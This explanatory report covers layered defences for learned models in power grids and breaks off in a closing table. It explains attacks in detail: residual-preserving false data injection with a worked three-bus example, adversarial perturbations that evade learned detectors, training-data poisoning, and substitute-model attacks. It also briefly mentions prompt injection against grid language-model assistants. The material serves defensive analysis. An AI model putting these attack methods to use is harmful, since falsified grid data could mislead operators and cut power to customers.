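# Defence in depth for machine learning in critical infrastructure: robust models, input cleaning, attack detection and human oversight in power grids

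## What is defence in depth, and where do power grids use learned models?

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several different barriers, on the assumption that each will sometimes fail. Engineers developed it for nuclear power plants, and computer security specialists later adopted it. Researchers and security agencies now recommend it for machine learning in power grids. Grid companies already use models fitted to data for forecasting, and laboratories are developing others to detect attacks, control generators or advise control room staff. Someone who can tamper with such a model's input data may be able to steer its output. The proposals share four layers of protection: models trained to withstand manipulation, cleaning of the input data, detectors for suspicious readings, and human operators who can overrule the result.

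### From reactors to computers

Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, date the concept's arrival in nuclear safety to the 1960s and early 1970s. Designers began by placing several physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. That was not enough, according to the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, because the barriers themselves need protecting. Early versions of the scheme had three levels. Experience, including the core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979, widened it to five:

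1. Conservative design and good construction prevent abnormal operation.
2. Control and surveillance systems catch abnormal operation when it happens anyway.
3. Dedicated safety systems control the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. Accident management limits severe accidents that go beyond the design.
5. Emergency response outside the plant reduces the harm from a radioactive release.

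Each level takes effect when the one before it fails. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) keeps the same five levels.

The scheme depends on the levels failing separately, and the IAEA report treats their independence as a key element. A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also disable the equipment meant to cope with it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several levels at once. They put duplicate safety systems in physically separate zones to protect against fire. Independent levels are not feasible for some events, such as the sudden rupture of the reactor vessel, so designers rely on extra margins, careful choice of materials and regular inspection. Having several levels does not justify running a plant with one of them missing.

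In computer security, the phrase covers a looser collection of measures, including locks and guards, encryption and intrusion detection, and staff procedures and training. The aim is still for a second control to hold when the first fails. But unlike a flood, an attacker may know exactly which layers are in place and look for a single manipulation that gets past all of them. The main question for power grids is whether the layers around a learned model still back each other up against such an attacker.

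### Inside a control centre

A few operators monitor and control a region's high-voltage grid from a control room staffed day and night. Instruments at substations measure voltages and power flows and report whether each switch is open or closed. A small computer on site, the remote terminal unit, sends these readings to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. SCADA also carries commands back to the substations, such as an instruction to open a circuit breaker. Computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment are called operational technology (OT). Even a small or mid-sized transmission operator collects thousands of measurements every few seconds (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024, *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*).

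Raw readings are noisy, and some are missing or wrong. State estimation turns them into the most likely voltages and phase angles across the network, using a mathematical model of how the lines connect. A conventional check, bad data detection, raises an alarm when the readings do not fit the estimated state.

Contingency analysis then uses the estimated state to calculate how power flows would change if the grid lost any one line, transformer or generator. The software removes each in turn, which can mean more than 9,000 cases in a single run for a territory as large as the western North American grid. Anderson and colleagues give an example from a synthetic training grid in which three lines run in parallel. One is out of service, and the other two each carry about 70% of their limit. An operator can see at a glance that if one of the two trips, the last line would have to carry 140% of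 its limit. The full calculation gives 134.8%, so the last line would trip as well, and the failure could spread.

The rule behind this exercise predates the current software. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, cites a requirement that the most severe single loss must not cause instability or cascading outages. The investigators found that FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the blackout began, did not routinely use effective contingency analysis. It also had no back-up monitoring tools when its main alarm system failed, so its operators did not recognise that the grid was deteriorating. After the blackout, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the continent's reliability standards, issued rules that require a real-time assessment at least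 every 30 minutes.

The tools still fail occasionally. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counts 220 reported cases over three years of control centres losing part or all of their energy management system (EMS), the software suite that includes SCADA and state estimation. Almost half involved state estimation or contingency analysis, and the median outage lasted about an hour. None led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customers' supply.

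Dispatch means deciding how much each power plant should produce. Staff and market software draw up a schedule a day ahead from a demand forecast, and real-time dispatch corrects it as conditions change. Between corrections, automatic generation control adjusts selected plants to hold the grid's frequency steady. Protective relays, installed beside the equipment, work separately and disconnect a faulty line without waiting for the control centre.

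The table's times for SCADA, analysis and emergency action come from Anderson and colleagues. The relay times come from Energy Central, a website for the utility industry, the frequency control times from Caltech lecture slides (2025), and the dispatch and scheduling times from training slides by ESMAP, the World Bank's energy programme.

| Function | Time scale | What acts |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Microseconds to milliseconds | Local devices |
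| SCADA readings | Every few seconds | Automatic collection |
| Automatic generation control | Restores frequency within a few minutes | Central software |
| State estimation and contingency analysis | Usually every 5 minutes, at least every 30 | Software, for operators to review |
| Relief of the most dangerous overloads | Within 15 minutes | Operators, who may cut off customers as a last resort |
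| Real-time dispatch | Within the last half-hour | Software and operators |
| Scheduling of power plants | Hours to two days ahead | Software and planners |

People carry out most control actions. They follow a fixed routine when speaking with field crews and neighbouring control centres, and some equipment still needs a crew to drive out and turn a crank. People can therefore use their judgement when a decision can wait a few minutes, but not when it must be made at the speed of a relay.

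### Learned components and how far they have got

A learned component is any part of the grid's software whose behaviour comes from fitting to data, such as a neural network that predicts tomorrow's demand, but not a relay with a fixed threshold. A working group of CIGRE, the international association of power system experts, surveyed 109 participants, 58 of them system operators, in 26 countries in 2022 and 2023 for *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*. The group then selected five uses by maturity and interest: renewable forecasting, assessment of the grid's stability after a disturbance, alarm management, visual inspection of equipment, and relief of congested lines. Deployment in 2026 is very uneven across such uses, with forecasting well ahead.

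The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, uses two learned forecasters, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are customers that can change their demand at short notice. Both average the results of seven kinds of model, and a neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather. The forecasts update hourly and cover two hours to a week ahead. Staff consult them in a tool for analysing market problems, so a person sees a bad forecast before it can affect a generator.

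Other companies are following. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* includes a headline about a partnership between Google and Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, on AI-driven forecasting. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) also finds utilities using AI to decide which equipment to maintain first. Wider use is held back by uneven results and by results that nobody can audit. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read" or why it acted as it did. A utility that cannot do this will struggle to trace errors, including those an attacker causes deliberately.

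**Fast substitutes for optimal power flow are still in development.** Optimal power flow calculates the cheapest generator settings that keep the grid within its limits. A stricter version also requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element, and it takes so long that ERCOT has to restrict how many studies it runs in real time. A model trained on many solved cases could return an approximate answer much faster. ERCOT listed this as a potential use in 2025 but had not deployed it. Researchers have also proposed learned tools for contingency analysis since the 1970s, but Anderson and colleagues concluded in 2024 that "few (if any)" had reached utility control rooms. They blame the grid's constantly changing layout, which makes it hard to assemble valid training data.

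The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for interconnection planning, which concerns how new projects connect to the grid (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*). Planners have far more time to correct a mistake than operators do in live control.

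**Attack detectors are mainly a research subject.** They are anomaly detectors used to find intruders by flagging data or behaviour unlike normal operation. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) describes a project that combines AI with detailed knowledge of power system operations to detect attacks in near real time. The project's laboratory, led by Saman Zonouz, has shown in several studies that false or manipulated data can trick AI systems. Zonouz warns that tools meant to protect the grid can give attackers new ways in.

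The closest example at ERCOT is a detector for unusual market prices, which was in development in 2025. Most price anomalies there came from faulty input data, and the existing rule-based check could miss some problems for more than six months. If accidental errors can go undetected for that long, carefully forged data might too, although market data is checked differently from the live readings in a control room.

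**Control agents are research projects.** A control agent chooses actions itself, and most learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator with a reward for good outcomes. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory lists one such project, HADREC, for real-time control in emergencies. Grid operators show little interest in giving up control. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States. Its chief strategy officer writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) that autonomous operation is not the aim and that the operator's discretion is "more important than ever".

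**Language-model assistants for live grid operation are still at the laboratory stage.** The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government energy laboratory, is building two, which Kroposki, its power systems director, presents in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. eGridGPT connects a language model to a simulated copy of the grid to test recommendations before an operator sees them. A companion tool sorts alarms, which can arrive at 1,000 an hour. In one scenario, it detects falling frequency, suggests adjusting the generators and waits for the operator to approve or reject the change.

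Kroposki notes that NERC's security rules currently bar control rooms from using cloud services, so the laboratory wants its assistant to run on a utility's own machines. The longer-term plan includes more automation, especially in emergencies, which is in some tension with PJM's emphasis on the operator.

Learned models are easier to adopt outside the control room. PJM already uses HyperQ, an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project, to check the paperwork in applications to connect to the grid. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), PJM's engineers expected AI's wider potential to take time to arrive.

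### The four layers on the path from meter to action

SCADA carries meter readings to a learned model, the model sends its output to an operator, and the operator sends commands to a breaker or a generator. Each proposed layer of protection applies at some point along this path.

Input preprocessing comes between SCADA and the model. It filters, transforms or repairs the data, for example by replacing an implausible demand reading with an estimate from neighbouring readings. Robust training strengthens the model itself before deployment. The best-known form is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on manipulated examples so that it learns to resist them. Anomaly detectors run alongside the model and compare the readings, or the model's output, with normal behaviour. Operators come last, between the model's recommendation and the command. If they distrust the model, they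 can switch to conventional automation or manual operation as a fallback.

Suppose an intruder lowers several demand readings by a few per cent. The preprocessing step might smooth out the change. If it does not, a robust model's forecast might barely change. A detector might flag the readings as inconsistent with the rest of the grid. If these defences fail, an operator might wonder why demand is so low on a hot afternoon.

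These layers are less separate than the fire zones of a reactor. The preprocessing step, the model and the detector may all use the same meter data, and much of what the operator sees also comes through SCADA, so one set of false readings could defeat all four layers. A phone call to a crew at the substation is a more independent check because it bypasses that equipment, but it takes time and someone has to think of it.

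### What the attacker knows

Two kinds of manipulation come up throughout the research, and a single attack can be both. False data injection alters measurements so that the control centre has a wrong picture of the grid. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a learned model give a wrong output.

How much damage either can do depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which reading to change, and by how much, to shift the output the most. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals. They usually try inputs and watch the results, or build a substitute model from similar data and look for inputs that fool it, since these may also fool the original. An outsider who has stolen some documents but not the model would fall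 between the two.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. An attacker can know the model without knowing the defence. For example, suppose a detector gives each set of readings a suspicion score and raises an alarm above 10. An attacker who has a perfect copy of the forecaster but doesn't know the detector exists may make a large change that scores 40 and sets off the alarm. An adaptive attacker looks for the most harmful change that can be made without scoring above 10. A trial against only the first attacker would count as a success for the detector, but it would not measure how much harm the adaptive attacker could do.

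## How can false data mislead a learned model in a grid?

An attacker who falsifies grid data usually has to get past bad data detection, the conventional check on meter readings, before the data reaches a learned model. Researchers showed in 2009 that an attacker who knows the grid's layout can do this. Others then trained learned detectors to catch such attacks, but later work found that changing the readings further could hide the attacks from those detectors too.

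### What bad data detection checks

Much of the theory uses a simplified description of power flow called the DC model. In this model, the power on a line equals the difference between the voltage phase angles at its two ends, divided by the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. With all the meter readings in a list z and the unknown angles in a list θ, the model is

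z = Hθ + e

The matrix H describes the lines' connections and reactances, and e is the random error of the meters. A grid has more meters than unknown angles, so the control centre can check the readings against each other.

State estimation finds the angles that fit the readings best. The usual method is weighted least squares, which gives more weight to more precise meters:

θ̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W holds one weight for each meter, the inverse of its error variance. The estimated angles imply a value for every reading, Hθ̂. The differences between the actual and implied readings are called residuals, and bad data detection raises an alarm if their overall size exceeds a threshold τ:

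‖z − Hθ̂‖ > τ

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Operators choose τ according to how many false alarms they will accept.

A broken meter usually sets off the alarm because its reading disagrees with the others. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can avoid the disagreement. Suppose the attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings and chooses a = Hc, where c is any set of errors in the angles. Multiplying Hc by (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW gives c, so the new estimate is θ̂ + c. The new residuals are

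(z + Hc) − H(θ̂ + c) = z − Hθ̂

The attack leaves the residuals unchanged, so if the original readings raised no alarm, the false ones will not either. The meters would have shown the same changes if the angles really had shifted by c.

### A worked example with three buses

A bus is a junction in the grid, usually at a substation, where lines, generators and customers connect. Suppose three buses form a triangle, and each line has a reactance of 1. The true flows, in normalised units, are P12 = 0.3 from bus 1 to bus 2, P23 = 0.2 from bus 2 to bus 3, and P13 = 0.5 from bus 1 to bus 3. The voltage angle difference between buses 1 and 3 is the same along either path, so the flows must satisfy P12 + P23 = P13.

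| Readings | P12 | P23 | P13 | Best-fitting flows | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0 |
| One altered | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 | about 0.17 |
| Two altered together | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0 |

Raising P12 alone to 0.6 breaks the rule by 0.3. If the meters are equally precise, least squares spreads the mismatch evenly, so each reading differs from its fitted value by 0.1. The size of the residual is √(3 × 0.1²), or about 0.17. If the meters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, a threshold of 0.06 would produce about three false alarms in every thousand checks. The residual from this attack is well above that threshold, so the check would detect it.

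Changing P23 to 0.5 and P13 to 0.8 leaves no residual because 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The estimated angle at bus 3 moves from −0.5 to −0.8, and the bus appears to draw 1.3 units of power instead of 0.7. An operator who believed this might start an unneeded generator or cut off customers to relieve a line that is not overloaded.

The threshold also lets some less careful attacks through. Raising P12 alone by 0.1 gives a residual of about 0.058, just under the limit. Liu and colleagues call attacks that exploit this tolerance generalised false data injection.

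Extra meters make the attack harder. If the control centre also measured the power entering or leaving each bus, the attacker would have to falsify those three readings too. But even in a large grid, the attacker may need to alter only a few meters. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that altering 10 meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into one angle.

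Getting the necessary knowledge and access is harder. Maintenance and equipment failures often change the grid's layout, and normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker must also tamper with meters, many of them in protected substations, or change the data on its way to the control centre. The DC model is also inaccurate for large grids. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) describes an equivalent attack for the more realistic AC model, but to calculate it the attacker also needs the estimated voltages and angles at the time of the attack.

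### How a learned detector can help, and how an attacker can fool it

The residual test only measures whether the readings in one snapshot agree. Developers train a learned detector on many snapshots, often labelled as normal or attacked, so it can also respond to combinations that are physically possible but unusual. In the example, bus 2 actually draws 0.1 units, the difference between the power arriving from bus 1 and the power continuing to bus 3. After the coordinated attack, it appears to supply 0.2 units. If bus 2 has never supplied power, a detector trained on past data could flag the readings even though their residual is zero.

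Chen and colleagues describe such detectors as effective against attacks that pass the residual test. However, an attacker can add an adversarial perturbation to the false data so that the detector classifies it as normal.

Suppose the attacker in the three-bus grid changes the readings to P12 = 0.4, P23 = 0.4 and P13 = 0.8. The residual is still zero. Bus 2 now appears to draw nothing, which looks less odd than a sudden supply of power, so a detector that relied on that clue might miss the attack. But the error is smaller, because bus 3 now appears to draw 1.2 units instead of the 1.3 in the original attack.

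### Fooling the detector while obeying the physics

An attacker's false readings must therefore both fool the learned detector and stay consistent enough with the physics to pass bad data detection. In the example, the attacker can't alter the three readings freely, because P12 + P23 must remain very close to P13.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, point out that one pixel in an image can change without any physical law requiring its neighbours to change too, whereas false grid readings have to satisfy physical equations. Images can also change suddenly from one frame to the next, while power readings usually change slowly because of the inertia of heavy machinery. Someone attacking an image classifier usually has the whole image, but grid readings come from meters spread over a large area. An attacker on the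 grid also has to calculate the false data before the readings go out of date, and to achieve much, the attack must change how the grid runs as well as the model's output.

Attack methods borrowed from image research often fail for these reasons. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), by a task force of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), compares the fast gradient sign method on images and on grid data. The method changes every input by the same amount, in whichever direction most increases the model's error. Larger changes quickly fooled an image classifier while barely altering the picture. When the target was a detector of false grid data, the success rate stayed low while the residual kept growing, and bad data detection flagged the attack before it became effective.

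Researchers have since adapted a slower method, which searches for the smallest change that works, so that it passes both checks. This usually weakens the original attack. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a measure of this effect called change of attack intensity, which is close to one when the attacker's intended error is preserved. Existing studies generally find that attacks that evade the detector more often score lower on this measure.

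The physical constraints therefore give defenders some help. One study that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found that power balance, operating limits and bad data detection made learned models for assessing the grid's stability harder to fool. An attacker who cannot reach a few key meters may fail completely. Tests that ignore these constraints can exaggerate the danger. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026), for example, most perturbations do not have to obey the power-flow equations, although the simulated grids also include an attacker who respects the physics.

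### Forecasts, control agents and training data

Some learned models use data that bad data detection never checks. Demand forecasting models, for example, rely on weather reports, which escape the check because no grid equation links tomorrow's temperature to today's line flows. Chen and Tan (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, falsified only the temperatures that a forecasting model received from an online weather service. They could raise or lower the demand forecast without knowing anything about the model or the grid. In their simulations, the errors raised the cost of dispatch and could lead operators to cut off customers.

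More recently, *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) examined how distorted forecasts affect power restoration on a local grid after an outage. Its black-box attacker queries the forecaster, which the paper describes as increasingly realistic because companies run forecasters on cloud platforms. Such an attack is less realistic inside US control rooms, where NERC bars cloud services.

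A control agent can also choose a harmful action because it receives false data about the grid. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tested an agent that manages congestion on a simulated 14-bus grid. With one type of perturbation at a 20% setting, the grid ran for about 95% as long as usual before failing completely. This is a modest effect, and the grid was very small. Control agents may also manage customers' demand, and *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) treats false observations as a way to make such agents change how much power customers use.

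**Poisoning happens earlier, while developers are training the model.** An attacker might corrupt readings as the utility collects them, swap the labels for normal and attacked data, or break into the server that stores the training set. Zhang and colleagues describe poisoning as two nested optimisation problems. The developer picks the parameters that best fit the training data, and the attacker picks the poisoned data that makes the resulting model perform worst. The fault stays in the model until someone retrains it on clean data. *Data Poisoning* (2024) calls this an overlooked threat to power grids. A crude version needs no knowledge of the model. For example, one test in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* flips 5, 10 or 20% of the training labels at random.

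Language-model assistants can be misled by text as well as numbers. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document that the assistant reads. Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that operators could then receive wrong recommendations.

### How much does the attacker need to know?

Researchers disagree about how serious black-box attacks are. *QSTAformer* (2025), a study of a model that assesses voltage stability, leaves them out of its tests on the grounds that they need many queries, which take a lot of resources and which simple defences can stop. This is reasonable for attacks that depend on queries, since a control centre is unlikely to let an outsider submit thousands of readings and see the results.

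*HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker who sends no queries. The attacker damages or disconnects power lines in one area, and the control centre combines three learned models to locate the damage. The attacker tries to make the centre misjudge which lines are affected by blocking readings from the area and falsifying some from the buses around it.

This attacker knows the local layout, has past readings from the area and its surroundings, and has intercepted some of the detector's past outputs. These records are enough to train a substitute model. A second model corrects the substitute's errors, some of which arise because the attacker and the control centre receive different readings. The attacker then looks for false data that fools the corrected substitute.

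The table gives the results when the attacker could alter up to nine readings, each by at most 25%. Ren and colleagues ran 1,000 test cases on each of two standard test grids.

| Result | 30-bus grid | 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged lines missed, before and after false data | 30% → 44% | 25% → 33% |
| Intact lines wrongly flagged, before and after | 5% → 50% | 30% → 42% |
| Fully located attacks in which the detector then missed a line | 74% | 46% |
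| The same, with random false data | 24% | 25% |

The attack did better than two rival methods that could query the detector. Those methods succeeded in 71% and 69% of the fully located cases on the 30-bus grid, and in 41% and 22% on the 118-bus grid. On the 30-bus grid, altering three readings lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines missed lines and false alarms, by 0.22, nearly as much as the 0.26 drop from altering nine.

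These results weaken the argument that black-box attacks are too demanding to matter, but the detector performed poorly even without false data. It found every damaged line in only 258 of the 1,000 cases on the smaller grid and 408 on the larger one. The attacker must also damage power lines, block communications and intercept the detector's outputs, so an attacker described as having limited knowledge still needs a lot of access.

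The study also leaves the double constraint largely untested. Its attack limits how many readings change and by how much, but does not require the false readings to pass the residual test. As countermeasures, Ren and colleagues suggest checking power-flow consistency and either encrypting the detector's confidence scores or making them less precise. Another paper from the same month, *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026), addresses the physics more directly, using a generator that learns approximate power-flow relationships from some sensors' past readings.

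### Attacks on real energy systems in 2025 and 2026

The attacks that companies and governments have reported look very different from these experiments. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck about 30 wind and solar installations in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, describes the attacks as purely destructive and compares them to arson. The attackers used wipers, programs that erase data. In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also hit a second heat and power plant in December 2025. The attackers reached it through a private mobile network, a route investigators had not seen before.

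*Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a small British power plant went offline for four days in July 2026 after an attack by suspected Iranian hackers. The outage did not noticeably affect the country's electricity supply. Nobody has said publicly how the attackers did it.

Other cases involved espionage or publicity. In August 2026, US authorities disrupted a China-backed operation that had used hacked internet-connected devices for years against targets including power companies and the Department of Energy, according to court records cited in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). In early December, Russian hackers replaced the home page of Kyiv's electricity distributor with propaganda during power cuts caused by Russian strikes (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian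 hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*). Days later, the security company Palo Alto Networks said that the Iran-linked group CyberAv3ngers had begun a new campaign against the US energy sector and was becoming more destructive (Geller, 2026, *U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers*).

Attackers are using AI too, mainly to break into computers faster. On 5 December 2026, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) warned of campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide. A Trump administration order requires agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The attackers' software automates the work from first surveying a target to stealing its data. The FBI lists technical signs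 such as password guessing and rapid probing of login pages, but does not describe falsified meter readings or attacks on grid models.

The warning covers prompt injection through emails, invoices or customer requests that an organisation's AI tools read. The FBI recommends that these tools be unable to change system settings without a person's approval. That advice would apply to a language-model assistant in a control room, although the FBI gives no example from a power grid.

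None of these public accounts describes an attack on a learned forecaster, detector or control agent in a grid. One likely reason is that few such models directly influence grid equipment yet. Attackers also have easier options, such as erasing a device's software, which requires access to the device but no knowledge of power flows or neural networks. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid did not depend on fooling a learned model either.

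The lack of public cases is weaker evidence than it may seem. Companies don't always disclose how an attack worked, as the British case shows, and the effect of successful false data might look like an ordinary forecasting error. Utilities that cannot reconstruct what a model read might be unable to tell the two apart. Automated break-ins could also make it easier to steal the grid layouts and past detector outputs that attackers in the laboratory studies start with.

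## Why are several layers proposed instead of one strong defence?

Nobody has found a single defence that stops every known attack on a learned model, and a serious mistake in running a grid can cut power to millions of people. Different defences have different weaknesses, so one may catch an attack that another misses. A second or third layer adds less protection the more often the layers fail together. A calculation that assumes they fail independently can easily be wrong by a factor of twenty.

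### The gaps in each defence

Encryption and authentication are the obvious candidates for one strong defence, but they only stop attackers from altering a reading on its way to the control centre. A model can still be fooled if an intruder controls the substation computer that encrypts the reading, or if an outside weather service supplies a false temperature. Zibaeirad, Koleini and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid*, call such measures essential but warn that they may not be enough against increasingly sophisticated attacks.

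Robust training leaves other gaps. Adversarial training mainly addresses altered inputs, but Zhang and colleagues also describe attacks that extract a model's parameters or exploit a flaw in the hardware or software that runs it. A model that resisted every small perturbation would still give wrong answers if an intruder took over its computer.

Checks for false data are of little use against attacks that leave the data accurate. Zhang and colleagues cite research on malware that changes how much power computers use. If it infected more than 2.5 million devices, the European grid could lose synchronisation, meaning that its generators would no longer turn in step. The meters would measure the swings in demand correctly, so bad data detection would find nothing wrong. A learned detector might detect the unusual pattern, but attackers can design perturbations to fool learned detectors too.

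The main technical argument for layers is that these gaps only partly overlap. In the three-bus example, the coordinated attack passed the residual test but made bus 2 appear to supply power, which a learned detector could flag. Extra checks also restrict the attacker, whose false data has to get past both the operators and the existing detectors.

The last argument for several layers is the scale of the possible harm. A spam filter that misses one message in a hundred is still useful, but the effects of one bad decision on a power grid can spread. The blackout of August 2003 affected an area with about 50 million people, and the official investigation cited estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for its cost in the United States. It was not caused by a cyberattack, but it shows how far a failure can spread when operators do not know the state of their grid. When losses can be that large,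 even a layer that rarely makes a difference could be worth its cost.

The argument for several layers is much weaker for a model that can do little damage. If a forecast only informs staff who study market problems, a few simple checks may be enough. A control agent that switches lines needs far more protection.

### What security agencies recommend

On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it in collaboration with the other seven. It covers all critical infrastructure, including power grids, and has four principles: understand AI, consider whether and how to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

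CISA and its partner agencies recommend safeguards at many points between the meter and the breaker, including encryption and access controls, testing away from live equipment, anomaly detection, human involvement in critical decisions, and a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They also advise companies to push data out of the operational network to the AI system, so that the system has no standing connection into that network. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

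One example is a model that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. The model can read operational data but cannot change anything. A statistical check flags unusual predictions, staff watch the results on a dashboard, and a log records every input and output. Security testers regularly try to break the system. These measures serve different purposes. The statistical check might catch a manipulated prediction, while the log would help investigators find out afterwards what the model had read. Most utilities reportedly cannot trace this now.

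The advice amounts to defence in depth, but the agencies give no estimate of how often the measures would fail together. Under the disclaimer, "all actions taken under this document are voluntary". Contributors included BP and several companies that sell security products, such as Cisco, Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks. These vendors know the field well, but they also benefit when utilities buy more layers of defence.

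### What the law requires

In North America, the binding rules are NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, which cover the security of grid computers in general. One of the newer standards, CIP-015-1, adds a layer of defence by requiring companies to monitor traffic inside networks that other standards already protect at the perimeter. This gives them a chance of noticing an intruder who gets through.

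NERC reviewed the standards in 2025 and drew up a roadmap for changing them. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, called the standards "the backbone of mandatory security controls" but said that conditions were changing faster than the standards, according to the American Public Power Association. Buchanan's (2026) slides, *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap*, list AI, cloud computing and network intrusion among the emerging risks that NERC used to assess the standards. The roadmap is a plan for future rules and does not itself require utilities to put any particular layer around a learned model.

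The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page explains that this is because a failure could endanger people's lives and health and cause appreciable disruption to social and economic activities.

Many learned components in a grid may fall outside this definition. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the category "a narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once. Recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so a detector that only looks for attackers would probably not count. A price forecaster is also unlikely to qualify, while a tool that protects lines from dangerous overloads is more likely to. The European Commission's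 *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are meant to help companies decide, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It calls for measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. The Act requires human oversight separately. A company that met all these requirements would end up with several layers of defence, but the Act does not specify how many, or how much manipulation a model must withstand. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU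 Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and argue that the missing standards and measurement methods should draw on machine learning research.

**The high-risk rules for electricity supply do not apply yet.** An amending regulation moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

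One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. No such standard exists yet for robustness against manipulated data.

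### How much do three checks achieve?

Several layers can miss far fewer attacks than one. If three checks each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given attack is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses come from a cause that defeats all three, such as a compromised computer that supplies their data. Then 2% of attacks (a fifth of 10%) get past all three checks for that reason. Each check also misses 8% of attacks for unrelated reasons, but all three miss the same attack this way in only about 0.05% of cases. The total is about 2.05%, twenty times the first answer. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor.

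The table extends the calculation to other numbers of checks. It also gives the false alarms expected if each check independently flags 1% of normal cases and one flag is enough to raise the alarm.

| Checks | Missed, if independent | Missed, if a fifth of misses are shared | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
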